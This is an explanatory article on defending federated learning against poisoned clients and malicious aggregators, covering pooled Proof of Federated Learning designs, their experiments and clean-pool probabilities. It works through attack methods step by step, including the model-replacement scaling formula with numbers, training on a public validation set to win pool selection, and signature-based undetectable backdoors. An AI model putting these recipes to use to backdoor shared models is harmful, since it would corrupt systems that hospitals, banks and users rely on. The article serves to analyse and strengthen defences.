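# Defending federated learning when every aggregator may be compromised

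## What do aggregators and pools do, and which of them can an attacker control?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any party sharing its data. A phone company can use it to improve a keyboard's word suggestions without collecting what people type, and a group of hospitals can train a shared diagnostic model without pooling patient records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the result, called an update, to a central machine. This machine, the aggregator (most papers call it the server), combines the updates into one new model.

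This arrangement keeps raw data with the clients, but an attacker who controls a client can send a harmful update, and one who controls the aggregator can publish a harmful model. Published work often calls both cases "compromised", although a defence against malicious clients may give no protection against a malicious aggregator.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides into five steps. First, the aggregator selects the clients for the round. It then sends them the current model and a program for training it. Each client runs the program on its own data to produce an altered copy of the model. The aggregator collects the results and combines them. Finally, it applies the combination to the shared model, which is used to start the next round. When the clients are phones,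 a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 of them and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. When the clients are organisations such as banks, there are usually between 2 and 100 in all.

The standard way of combining the results is federated averaging, or FedAvg. A model is a long list of numbers, its weights, and FedAvg averages each weight over the clients, with more influence for clients that hold more data:

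w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the value that client k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples it holds, and n is the total for all clients in the round. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples and return 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 for one weight. The new value is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.65.

Averaging whole networks in this way works only because all clients start the round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate small samples and averaged their weights. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random weights, but it outperformed both networks when they had started from the same ones. Clients therefore depend on the aggregator for their starting model as well as the result, and McMahan and colleagues concede that federated learning still requires some trust in the server.

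### What a malicious client can do

The aggregator never receives the training data, so it cannot directly check whether a client trained honestly. A malicious client can corrupt the data it trains on (data poisoning) or alter the update itself (model poisoning). Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because corrupted data do harm only through the resulting update, which the attacker could have submitted without corrupting any data.

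The simplest kind of data poisoning is label flipping. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as systematically changing labels from one class to another while leaving the examples untouched, as when a client relabels every 3 as an 8. The attacker usually aims to make the model worse in general. Label flipping can work very well against a plain average. In *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026), it lowered FedAvg's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.46 on the task of telling smiling faces from unsmiling ones, slightly worse than random guessing.

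A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in the input, and then gives an output the attacker chose. The trigger may be artificial, like the white box that García-Márquez and colleagues put in the corner of their images, or it may be an ordinary feature of the scene. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) taught an image classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds, so nobody needs to alter the image to trigger the backdoor.

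A client that merely trains on such examples and submits the result achieves little, since the average dilutes its contribution and the model soon forgets the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this with model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges its update so that it survives the averaging. The derivation is short. Write G for the current value of a weight and pₖ = nₖ / n for client k's share of the data. FedAvg is then the same as

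G_new = G + Σₖ pₖ (wₖ − G).

The attacker, client a, wants the new value to be X. Late in training the honest clients' changes are small and roughly cancel, which leaves only the attacker's own term in the sum. Setting G + pₐ (wₐ − G) equal to X gives

wₐ = G + (X − G) / pₐ.

In other words, the attacker takes the change it wants and divides it by its own share of the average. (The original derivation gives every client an equal share, and the scaling factor is then the number of participants divided by the aggregator's learning rate.)

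In the three-client example, the weight is now 0.65. The two honest clients, with 300 and 600 examples, return 0.67 and 0.64. The attacker has only 100 examples and wants the weight to be 0.90, so it submits 0.65 + 0.25 / 0.1 = 3.15. The aggregator computes 0.1 × 3.15 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.90. With a tenth of the data, the attacker can set this weight exactly, and it can do the same for every other weight in the model.

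In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 10 of 100 clients took part in each round. One malicious client raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor to almost 100 per cent in a single round, and that accuracy then gradually declined. An attacker controlling 1 per cent of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker controlling 20 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how realistic the attack is. It works best when the model has nearly finished learning, and a value of 3.15 stands out beside 0.67 and 0.64. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems than slow poisoning over many rounds. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty for looking unusual to the attacker's training objective, and the resulting models evaded fairly sophisticated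 anomaly detectors.

### Two measures of success

Researchers who test a defence against backdoors report two figures. Main-task accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered test data. Backdoor accuracy is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model labels as the attacker intended, so defenders want it to be low.

Main-task accuracy can stay high during a successful attack because triggers are rare or absent in ordinary test data. One trigger in the 2018 experiments was a green car, which appears in 30 of the image collection's 60,000 pictures. If a model mislabelled all 30, its accuracy over the whole collection would fall by 0.05 percentage points. García-Márquez and colleagues report a similar result for handwritten digits. Under a backdoor attack, FedAvg finished with a main-task accuracy of 0.98, against 0.99 with no attack, and its backdoor accuracy was also 0.98.

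Backdoor accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because its floor differs between experiments. When a pixel-pattern attack failed completely in the 2018 work, backdoor accuracy stayed at 10 per cent, which is chance level with ten classes. In the digit experiments of García-Márquez and colleagues, it is about 80 per cent even where they conclude that the attack failed. They base that conclusion on the loss, a measure of error that reflects the model's confidence, and interpret a high loss as a sign that the model gives the attacker's label with little confidence. That interpretation does not follow, at least if the loss is the usual cross-entropy. With ten classes, the loss on an image is at most 2.3 when the model ranks the attacker's label first. One robust rule in these tests has a backdoor accuracy of 78 per cent and an average loss of 13.77, so nearly all of that loss must come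 from the 22 per cent of images on which the backdoor did not work, and we can infer very little from the average about the model's confidence on the rest.

Accuracy can conceal even a crude attack when one class is much larger than the other. Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, simulated a fraud-detection task in which about 30 per cent of cases were fraud and five of the twenty clients reversed and doubled their updates. FedAvg's accuracy under attack was 0.677, close to the 0.70 or so that a model would score by always answering "no fraud". But its F1-score on the fraud class, which combines the share of fraud cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.722 without the attack to 0.030.

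### Robust rules, pools and blockchains

The obvious fix is to replace the plain average with a rule such as the median. The median of 0.64, 0.67 and 3.15 is 0.67, and whatever number the attacker submits, the median stays between the two honest values. A robust aggregation rule is any rule that limits the influence of a bounded number of bad updates in this way. The number of bad updates it is set to withstand is its tolerance, f. Other examples are the trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values before averaging, and Krum, which picks an update close to its neighbours.

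Such rules work only under certain conditions. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, point out that any defence based on what most clients do needs an honest majority, since a malicious majority would define what looks normal. Honest updates also differ when the data are non-IID, meaning that their distribution varies from client to client, and an attacker can hide among those differences. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the aggregator only the sum of the updates, so it cannot take their median.

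As an added defence, some designs divide the clients into separate groups, or pools, each with its own aggregator. The pools do not communicate during a round. Each produces one candidate model, and the system then selects from these candidates, so a malicious client can spoil only its own pool's candidate. A pool is clean if its aggregator and all its clients are honest, and infiltrated if its aggregator is honest but at least one client is malicious.

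Multiple aggregators need a way to settle which candidate becomes the shared model, and several designs use a blockchain for this. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly. Each entry contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the links that follow. A consensus mechanism is the procedure the computers use to agree on the next entry. The aggregators in these designs are often called miners.

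A blockchain thus adds a shared record that is hard to rewrite and a way to agree on the next entry. Where a miner does the aggregating, neither shows that the model in an entry is an honest combination of the pool's updates, because the hash preserves whatever the miner supplied. The agreement also depends on a trust condition. *DP2Guard* (2025), for instance, requires more than two thirds of the blockchain's nodes to be trustworthy. Avent and colleagues describe a variant in which the participating computers all run the aggregation as a shared program. That removes the single aggregator, but on many platforms it would make the updates public unless the designers added further protection.

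### Three levels of compromise

In the mildest relevant case, every pool is infiltrated but every aggregator follows the protocol. The attacker controls its clients' data, their training procedure and the weights they submit, and it can change tactics between rounds. It cannot change the aggregation rule or how honest clients train. In the running example, the attacker can submit a weight of 3.15, but if the aggregator takes the median, the aggregated weight is still 0.67.

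García-Márquez and colleagues test this case under the heading "all miners compromised", by which they mean that every miner has at least one malicious client in its pool. Their threat model gives the adversary control of clients only, not miners. They say that their design does not depend on the integrity of any server, but their experiments cannot support this claim because every miner in them computes its candidate honestly.

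At the next level, some aggregators are malicious and others are honest. According to *PRoVeFL* (2026), malicious servers may drop or alter updates, send clients false global models, and collude to learn what individual clients submitted. Defences rely on the remaining honest servers, but differ in how many they need. *PRoVeFL* requires one, while *DIST-FL* (2026) requires a bare majority, f + 1 honest servers against f malicious ones. *DIST-FL* also runs the aggregation inside protected hardware, where the attacker can block messages but cannot change the running code.

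A design can use two servers and still depend on both being honest. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) splits each update between two aggregators so that neither can read it alone, but its threat model explicitly excludes malicious or colluding aggregators. *DP2Guard* likewise assumes that its two servers follow the protocol. In both designs, the second server protects the clients' privacy, but the correctness of the result still depends on trusting the servers.

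At the most severe level, all aggregators are malicious. A system with a single aggregator reaches this level as soon as that machine is compromised. According to *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), such an aggregator can publish a model that does not match the updates it received; falsify the intermediate steps of a robust rule, such as the scores and thresholds that decide which updates to keep; and leave out, reweight or replace individual updates. None of these attacks requires a malicious client. The aggregator in the example could receive three honest values, publish 0.90 and claim it was the median, and a client that knows only its own value could not recompute the median. A malicious aggregator also threatens privacy. In *No More Guessing* (2026), the server alters the model it sends out so that it can reconstruct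 training data from the clients' replies, and the clients apply the altered model without checking it.

### The trusted aggregator as a standard assumption

A robust rule helps only if the aggregator runs it, and most work on robust rules assumes it does. Mármol Campos and colleagues write, "We assume the aggregator is trustworthy and not compromised." Shome and Eiers assume an honest server and malicious clients, which they describe as the standard setting for evaluating robust rules.

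Assuming that the aggregator is honest is a fair simplification for a study of filtering methods. It lets the study focus on whether the filter works, and a company that trains a model for its own product has little reason to sabotage it. The assumption is much harder to justify when many parties run aggregators and nobody can vouch for all of them, as in a pooled blockchain design.

Assuming an honest-but-curious server can also conflict with a paper's intended setting. Nayak argues that banks and hospitals cannot count on a server being merely curious about their data, but then models a server that follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can. The paper's security analysis lists an actively malicious server as a residual risk that would need additional cryptographic protection.

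Lesaignoux and colleagues review the main robust rules, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, and observe that all of them depend on the aggregator applying them honestly. Their own design instead requires the aggregator to prove that it applied the stated rule. This restricted their choice of rule, and they had to replace several operations of *FLAegis*, which two of them helped develop, because those operations are difficult to verify efficiently.

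## How does a defence that needs one clean pool work, and what happens without one?

Proof of Federated Learning (PoFL) is the clearest example of a defence that needs one clean pool. The network scores the pools' candidate models on test data and keeps the best one, so a model that a malicious client has spoiled should lose to a clean one.

### An energy-saving scheme that became a defence

PoFL did not begin as a security measure. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Proof of Federated Learning*, wanted to cut the energy that blockchains waste. In Bitcoin, computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next entry to the record and collects a reward. The puzzle has no other use, yet Qu and colleagues cite a report that Bitcoin consumes about as much electricity in a year as Austria. They proposed that the computers compete by training a useful model instead. Bitcoin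 miners already worked in pools under a manager, which is much the same structure as clients under an aggregator. (In the 2019 paper the "miners" are the clients, not the aggregators.)

In the original design, a customer called the requester posts a task and a reward on a platform. Each aggregator sends its clients a starting model, collects their encrypted updates, decrypts and combines them, and repeats this until the platform's deadline. It then measures the finished model's accuracy on the requester's test data and publishes a block with the claimed accuracy and the information needed to check it. Other computers, called full nodes, check the claims from highest to lowest accuracy until they find a true one. The pool that made that claim delivers its model to the requester and receives the reward.

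Later accounts hold this contest in every training round. In the version that García-Márquez and colleagues describe in 2026, each aggregator fetches the current global model from the latest block and runs an ordinary FedAvg round with its own clients. The network then compares all the candidates on a public validation set. The winning aggregator writes its model to the blockchain, and every pool starts the next round from that model. If Lᵢ is the candidate from pool i and D is the validation set, the rule is

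G_new = Lⱼ, where j is the pool with the highest accuracy(Lᵢ, D).

An update from a losing pool has no effect on the shared model, however much the attacker enlarged it, whereas in a single average it could overwrite the whole model. The losing pools' work is wasted, which García-Márquez and colleagues concede could matter when client data differ greatly. In their tests without an attack, though, PoFL's final accuracy was within 0.01 of FedAvg's on all four image collections.

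Qu and colleagues simulated the market for training data, the speed of training and the resources needed to check a model, but they ran no poisoning experiments. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) were the first to test PoFL as a defence, in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*. They reasoned that a contest decided by accuracy should favour the clean pool, because label flipping lowers accuracy directly and a backdoor gives the model a second task that may conflict with the first and so lower accuracy slightly.

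### What the defence depends on

That reasoning relies on several conditions that a scheme designed to save energy had little need to guarantee. The pools must be separate, so that a malicious client affects only one candidate. Every round must have a clean pool. The test data must represent the real task and be out of the attacker's reach, and somebody honest must check the claimed scores. The clean candidate must also outscore the poisoned ones, because the selection uses only the score.

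The defence needs a clean pool in every round because all pools start from the previous round's winning model. If a backdoored model wins once, the clean pools train that model in the next round, and the backdoor may take a long time to fade. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how long backdoors survived in ordinary single-server FedAvg after 300 rounds of attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a fixed-pattern backdoor still worked on more than half of the triggered images for 263 of the next 300 rounds. On handwritten characters it lasted 48 rounds. The paper used a low server learning rate to compare defences. A low rate makes backdoors last longer, so PoFL might recover faster than this.

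#### Who holds the test data?

In the original design, the requester keeps the test data private. It encrypts the examples with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, and sends them to the pool. The pool computes the first layer of its network on the encrypted examples, adds random numbers to hide the results, and returns them. The requester decrypts these masked values and sends them back. The pool subtracts its random numbers and runs the remaining layers. A second protocol counts how many predicted labels match the true ones without revealing either side's labels to the other. In simulation, a full node took less than two seconds to check a model on 10,000 examples.

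This procedure hides the labels from the pool, but it protects the examples less well. The pool learns the first-layer values, each of which is a weighted sum of the numbers in a test example, with weights the pool chose. In the simulated network, an example consists of 256 numbers and the next layer has 16 nodes, so one accuracy check gives the pool 16 equations in 256 unknowns. Pools measure accuracy repeatedly during training, so a pool that varied its weights could collect 256 independent equations in 16 checks, solve for the example, and label it with its own model.

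A public validation set is simpler, since anyone can recompute a score, but an attacker can also train on it. *A Platform-Free Proof of Federated Learning Consensus Mechanism for Sustainable Blockchains* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the attacks that a proof of federated learning (PoFL) system must resist, because a pool could train on the released test data and submit a seemingly perfect model with little effort. The paper also criticises the central platform in the original PoFL design, which could reveal tasks early to pools it favours.

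The remedy is to make both sides commit in advance. The requester publishes a hash of the test data along with the task, so it cannot change the data later. Each pool submits a hash of its finished model before the deadline. The requester releases the test data only after that, and the validators (the computers that rank the models) reject any model whose hash arrived late. This prevents a pool from training on the test data unless the requester leaked it.

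The method suits a single contest at the end of training better than one in every round, because released data cannot be reused. Suppose a system ran 100 rounds, as in the 2026 experiments, and each round needed 2,000 fresh images, the size of the CIFAR-10 validation set in the 2025 experiments. It would need 200,000 labelled images, more than three times the 60,000 in CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also assume that trainers follow the training procedure honestly, apart from copying models and a few other kinds of cheating, so they did not design their method to handle backdoors.

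*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) instead uses private test sets with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. It argues that private sets are more diverse, and that a node's changing scores on a public set can leak information about its training data. But the proof doesn't cover the choice of test data, so a node that could choose its own test examples could choose easy ones and still produce a valid proof.

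A more basic objection applies to all of these schemes. Dao and colleagues argue that giving the server its own clean data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning, and their benchmark gives the server none. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a requester that owns a test set violates nobody's privacy by using it. But the objection is reasonable where federated learning is most useful, as with hospital records or private messages, because a good public sample of such data may not exist.

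#### What does checking a score establish?

The designs also differ in who checks the scores. Full nodes check them in Qu and colleagues' design, and the other aggregators do in the 2025 account. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), each client attaches a proof of its model's accuracy, and a model needs votes from two thirds of all clients to pass.

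Such checks catch a false accuracy claim, but a backdoored model can have high accuracy, which its submitter can report truthfully. This weakens the claim in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) that choosing a leader by validation accuracy, as a related mechanism called Proof of Quality does, "directly addresses" model poisoning. In Proof of Quality, as in the zero-knowledge mechanism, the top scorer becomes the leader and aggregates the models that the others submitted, rather than simply installing its own. A backdoored model can therefore enter the average without winning, so both mechanisms lose PoFL's main advantage, which is that losing candidates have no influence.

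### One infiltrated pool, then all of them

García-Márquez and colleagues tested PoFL in 2025 on three image collections. They divided 200 clients among three pools for EMNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 100 clients between two pools for CIFAR-10. They set aside a fifth of the test images for choosing the winner. They ran two scenarios, both with honest aggregators. In one, a single malicious client took part in a round. In the other, each pool contained one malicious client, making three in total for EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST and two for CIFAR-10.

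The label-flipping results below are accuracies in the last round. The FedAvg columns show a single server without pools, facing the same number of attackers.

| Images | FedAvg, one attacker | PoFL, one attacker | FedAvg, two or three attackers | PoFL, one attacker in every pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0.893 | 0.992 | 0.923 | 0.920 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.826 | 0.905 | 0.832 | 0.734 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.286 | 0.962 | 0.616 | 0.564 |

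PoFL worked very well with one attacker but failed with more. The number of attackers cannot by itself account for this, because adding one or two did not worsen the single server's result in the FedAvg columns. The difference for PoFL was that it no longer had a clean pool. It then did worse than the undefended server on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, including when results are averaged over the last ten rounds.

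The backdoor results show the same reversal. With one attacker, PoFL's backdoor accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.12, about chance level for ten classes, while FedAvg's was at least 0.96. With an attacker in every pool, PoFL's backdoor accuracy on EMNIST was 1.000. For the other two datasets, the paper reports two different results for what should be the same experiment: 0.819 and 0.998 on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.853 and 0.897 on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded in both sets of results, but the figures are clearly not reliable to three decimal places.

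García-Márquez and colleagues draw the obvious conclusion. They call the assumption that a clean pool always exists "optimistic" and say that it may be unrealistic in practice. With three pools, an attacker needs only three well-placed clients to defeat it. (How likely this is when clients join pools at random is the subject of the next section.)

Their 2026 follow-up divided each of these three collections among 200 clients and added CelebA-S, the task of recognising smiling faces. Each CelebA-S client held pictures of only one person, so the data were strongly non-IID. In every experiment, 75 clients took part in each round. The table gives PoFL's results in the last of 100 rounds, with the network selecting the candidate with the lowest loss.

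| Images | No attack | Label flipping, one pool infiltrated | Label flipping, all pools infiltrated | Backdoor, one pool infiltrated (main task / backdoor) | Backdoor, all pools infiltrated (main task / backdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-S | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.96 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.89 |
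| EMNIST | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.98 |

Under label flipping, one infiltrated pool made almost no difference. When every pool was infiltrated, the CelebA-S model did about as well as random guessing, and the CIFAR-10 model, which chooses among ten classes, did only slightly better than that. The digit model lost five percentage points, so the damage depends heavily on the task.

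The exact size of each fall is uncertain. A single server has no pools, so García-Márquez and colleagues treat the two attack scenarios as equivalent for plain FedAvg, and its two sets of results are in effect repeats of one experiment. FedAvg's final accuracy on EMNIST was 0.11 in one set and 0.98 in the other, and on Fashion-MNIST it was 0.88 and 0.32. Accuracy under this attack can swing widely between rounds, so the final figure depends heavily on which round is last. PoFL was steadier. With all pools infiltrated, its average accuracies over the last ten rounds were 0.49, 0.20, 0.82 and 0.91, in the order of the table. These are close to its final figures, so theLAST round alone does not explain its failure.

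The backdoor figures are harder to interpret. With one pool infiltrated, PoFL's backdoor accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.79, although it was near 0.1 for a similar attack in the 2025 tests. Among the seven methods that resisted the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, backdoor accuracy falls with main-task accuracy, from 0.76 for the method with a main-task accuracy of 0.91 to 0.69 for the one at 0.82. If backdoor accuracy measured only the attacker's success, there would be no reason for a better classifier to score higher. The pattern would make sense if many of the test images carried no trigger and the correct label counted as a success, but this is a guess.

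The changes between scenarios are therefore more informative than the absolute values. On EMNIST, backdoor accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.98 when all pools were infiltrated, and the backdoor loss fell from 5.42 to 0.09, so the model had learned the attacker's task almost perfectly. Its main-task accuracy was also 0.98. On CelebA-S, backdoor accuracy did not change, and the evidence that the attack succeeded is a fall in the loss from 1.34 to 0.54.

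### Why selection failed

PoFL chooses among finished models and cannot repair any of them. Suppose three pools produce models with accuracies of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.20. The network takes the first, so the attack fails. If every pool contains a label-flipping client, the accuracies might be 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12. The network still takes the best model, at 0.20, and all the pools start the next round from it. Most of the clients in that pool may have trained honestly, but their good updates are already mixed with the bad one. García-Márquez and colleagues blame the lack of a robust aggregation rule inside the pools.

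With a backdoor, however, all the candidates can look good, because accuracy on ordinary test images barely measures how a model responds to the trigger. When all pools were infiltrated on EMNIST, the winning score was 0.98, and an observer who saw only that score would have had little reason for concern.

Changing the score does not solve this. The 2026 design allows any quality measure in place of accuracy, and García-Márquez and colleagues tried both accuracy and loss. When all pools were infiltrated, PoFL's EMNIST model ended at 0.98 on both the main task and the backdoor with either measure. A score that penalised the backdoor directly would have to include inputs with the trigger, which a defender does not normally know.

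### Could a backdoor win against a clean pool?

PoFL depends on at least one pool being clean, an assumption that looks fragile. Even if a clean pool exists, it protects the model only if it wins, and a skilled attacker would try to outscore it.

The simplest explanation for one result in the 2026 experiments is that an infiltrated pool won at least one round although a clean pool was available. On CIFAR-10, with only one pool infiltrated and selection by loss, PoFL's backdoor accuracy peaked at 0.94 during training and ended at 0.70. Its backdoor loss fell as low as 0.27 and ended at 5.96. The peak accuracy and lowest loss are slightly better for the attacker than those of undefended FedAvg, which were 0.91 and 0.30. The backdoor was gone by the last round. With selection by accuracy, backdoor accuracy peaked at only 0.73, so there is no similar sign of an infiltrated pool winning. García-Márquez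 and colleagues write that the compromised pool is "frequently discarded", which leaves room for exceptions.

That attacker put a fixed white box in the corner of its images and enlarged its update, without trying to win the contest. When every pool was infiltrated, the attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 0.96 to 0.86. A clean pool can easily beat a model with that loss. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its backdoor was relatively simple and that stealthier ones need further study.

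A public validation set gives the attacker a much better option. A malicious client can train on the validation images with their correct labels, and on images that carry its trigger. It then uses model replacement to make its pool's FedAvg candidate roughly the attacker's own model. A network that has memorised 2,000 validation images can score close to 100 per cent on them, while a clean candidate scores perhaps 96. The poisoned model then wins, even though every aggregator is honest, every score is accurate and the other pools are clean. Neither paper by García-Márquez and colleagues tests this attack. It follows directly from the one Wang and colleagues describe, and I can see nothing in the 2026 version of PoFL that would stop it.

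Private test data would prevent this, but the backdoored model could still win by chance. Suppose that a careful backdoor lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, or two images in 2,000, and that exactly one of the two models is right on 40 of the validation images. On average, the clean model is right on 21 of those 40 and the backdoored model on 19. With a random sample of images, the backdoored model would still score higher about a third of the time. A larger test set reduces this risk but does not remove it, and the attacker can try again in every round.

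In theory, an attacker can add a backdoor with practically no loss of accuracy. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this to any classifier with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which the attacker can hide in tiny changes to the input. If it does, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, so they would get the same score on any ordinary test set, public or private.

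This result applies more naturally to a malicious aggregator than to a malicious client, because the attacker has to build the signature check into the model, and a client that only returns weights for a fixed network may be unable to add one. The guarantee also covers only observers who test the model's answers. Someone who inspected the network itself might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that remain hidden under full inspection, but for two simpler kinds of model, not for the deep networks in the PoFL experiments.

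Such a backdoor is still a serious threat to PoFL. Suppose there are three evenly matched pools. Two are clean, and the third has a malicious aggregator that trains honestly and then adds the backdoor. Its candidate scores exactly as well as it would have without the backdoor, so it wins about one round in three. The chance that it never wins in ten rounds is (2/3)¹⁰, which is less than 2 per cent. One win may be enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature-based backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, which honest clients would use in the next round.

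Even a clean winner is not always safe. Some attackers adapt the trigger to the model by searching for a small image change that the model already tends to associate with the target class. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers worked on up to 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images before the attacker had poisoned any model.

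## How likely is it that no pool is clean?

PoFL fails when every pool is infiltrated. Its tests cannot measure how often this would happen, because García-Márquez and colleagues chose which pools the attackers were in. They still describe the redundancy of pools as a "probabilistic guarantee" of fault tolerance. The strength of that guarantee depends on how many clients are malicious and how they get into their pools.

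### Random placement

Suppose that every aggregator is honest, a fraction p of clients is malicious, and each of M pools has s randomly drawn clients. One client is honest with probability 1 − p, so all s clients in a pool are honest with probability (1 − p)^s. The pool is infiltrated with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s, and raising this to the power M gives the chance that all the pools are. Therefore

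P(at least one clean pool) = 1 − (1 − (1 − p)^s)^M.

The 2026 experiments have 75 clients in each round. If these form three pools of 25 and 10 per cent of clients are malicious, each pool is clean with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 0.07. All three are infiltrated with probability 0.93³, or about 0.80, so the chance of at least one clean pool is about 20 per cent. With fifteen pools of five, each pool is clean with probability 0.59, and the chance that all fifteen are infiltrated is about 1.5 in a million.

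However, PoFL needs a clean pool in every round. If the system draws new clients each round, the chance that all R rounds have a clean pool is the one-round chance raised to the power R. The table shows this chance for the 100 rounds of the 2026 experiments.

| Malicious clients | 3 pools of 25, one round | 3 pools of 25, all 100 rounds | 15 pools of 5, one round | 15 pools of 5, all 100 rounds |
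|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.998% | 99.8% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 33% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| 10% | 20% | under 0.001% | 99.9998% | 99.98% |
| 30% | 0.04% | under 0.001% | 93.7% | 0.14% |

If 30 per cent of clients are malicious, at least one of fifteen small pools is clean in about 94 per cent of rounds. Over 100 rounds, an average of six have no clean pool, and the chance that every round has one is only about 0.1 per cent. Later training may repair the damage from label flipping, but a backdoor inserted in a single round can last for many rounds.

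Pool size makes a large difference. For a 99 per cent chance of a clean pool in all 100 rounds, the malicious fraction must stay below about 0.2 per cent with three pools of 25, but it can reach about 14 per cent with fifteen pools of five.

Smaller pools train each candidate model on less data. The winning model contains the work of only five clients, and the network discards the work of the other 70. If clients' updates vary independently, the random error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the error with five clients is about 2.2 times the error with 25. Non-IID data make this worse, since five clients may have no examples of some classes. A noisy clean candidate can also lose to a poisoned one, so smaller pools make it less certain that a clean pool wins, even though they make it more likely that one exists.

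The formula treats every draw as independent, as if the supply of clients were unlimited. With exactly 20 malicious clients among 200, three pools of 25 would include a clean one about 17 per cent of the time, not the 20 per cent the formula gives. The 100-round figures also assume a new draw in each round. If the same clients stayed in the same pools throughout, there would be only one draw, and the 94 per cent would apply to the whole of training. However, a bad draw would then leave PoFL with no clean pool in any round.

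### Chosen placement

An attacker who can choose its pools needs only one client in each, so M malicious clients are enough to compromise M pools. With three pools of 25, that is 4 per cent of the participants. The attack is somewhat harder if each pool has more members than it uses in a round. Suppose 200 clients belong permanently to three pools of about 67, and each pool picks 25 of its members per round. One malicious client in each pool then takes part in about 37 per cent of rounds. All three take part together in about 5 per cent, so about five rounds in 100 still have no clean pool.

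Random assignment prevents attackers from choosing their pools. Three attackers can fall into three pools in 27 equally likely ways, six of which put one in each pool, so they cover every pool with probability 2/9. If attackers keep joining at random until every pool has one, the first always reaches a new pool, reaching a second pool takes 1.5 more attackers on average, and reaching the third takes another 3. The average total is 5.5, compared with 3 when attackers can choose. With fifteen pools of five, random assignment raises the number of clients the attacker needs from 15 to about 36 on average.

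Randomness thus roughly doubles the number of attackers required. Even this advantage disappears if a client can leave a pool it does not want and register again under another name. A system that relies on random assignment therefore needs some control over identities, as well as a random draw that no aggregator can influence.

### How many clients are malicious in practice?

In the largest systems, the fraction of compromised clients may never be high enough to make pools fail. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most about 0.1 per cent of clients, or take full control of about 0.01 per cent. Earlier papers on attacks that lower general accuracy had assumed that 20 to 50 per cent of clients were compromised. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker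 with a quarter of its clients would control about 250 million phones.

Building such an army is expensive. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, rent a large botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware services and keep the malicious code working as the target app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that engineers able to do this could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

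If 0.1 per cent of clients are malicious, a pool of 25 is clean about 97.5 per cent of the time, and three such pools are all infiltrated only about once in 66,000 rounds. Even without pools, a plain average may cope with data poisoning at this level. In a test on handwritten characters, poisoning by 0.1 per cent of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent. But accuracy fell to 73.4 per cent when only 0.01 per cent of clients manipulated their updates directly.

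This reassurance has limits. The fractions come from surveys and discussions with experts, and nobody measured the number of attackers in a live system. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The experiments do not cover backdoors. The argument also depends on the operator already keeping out fake accounts, which a company like Google can do better than an open blockchain network.

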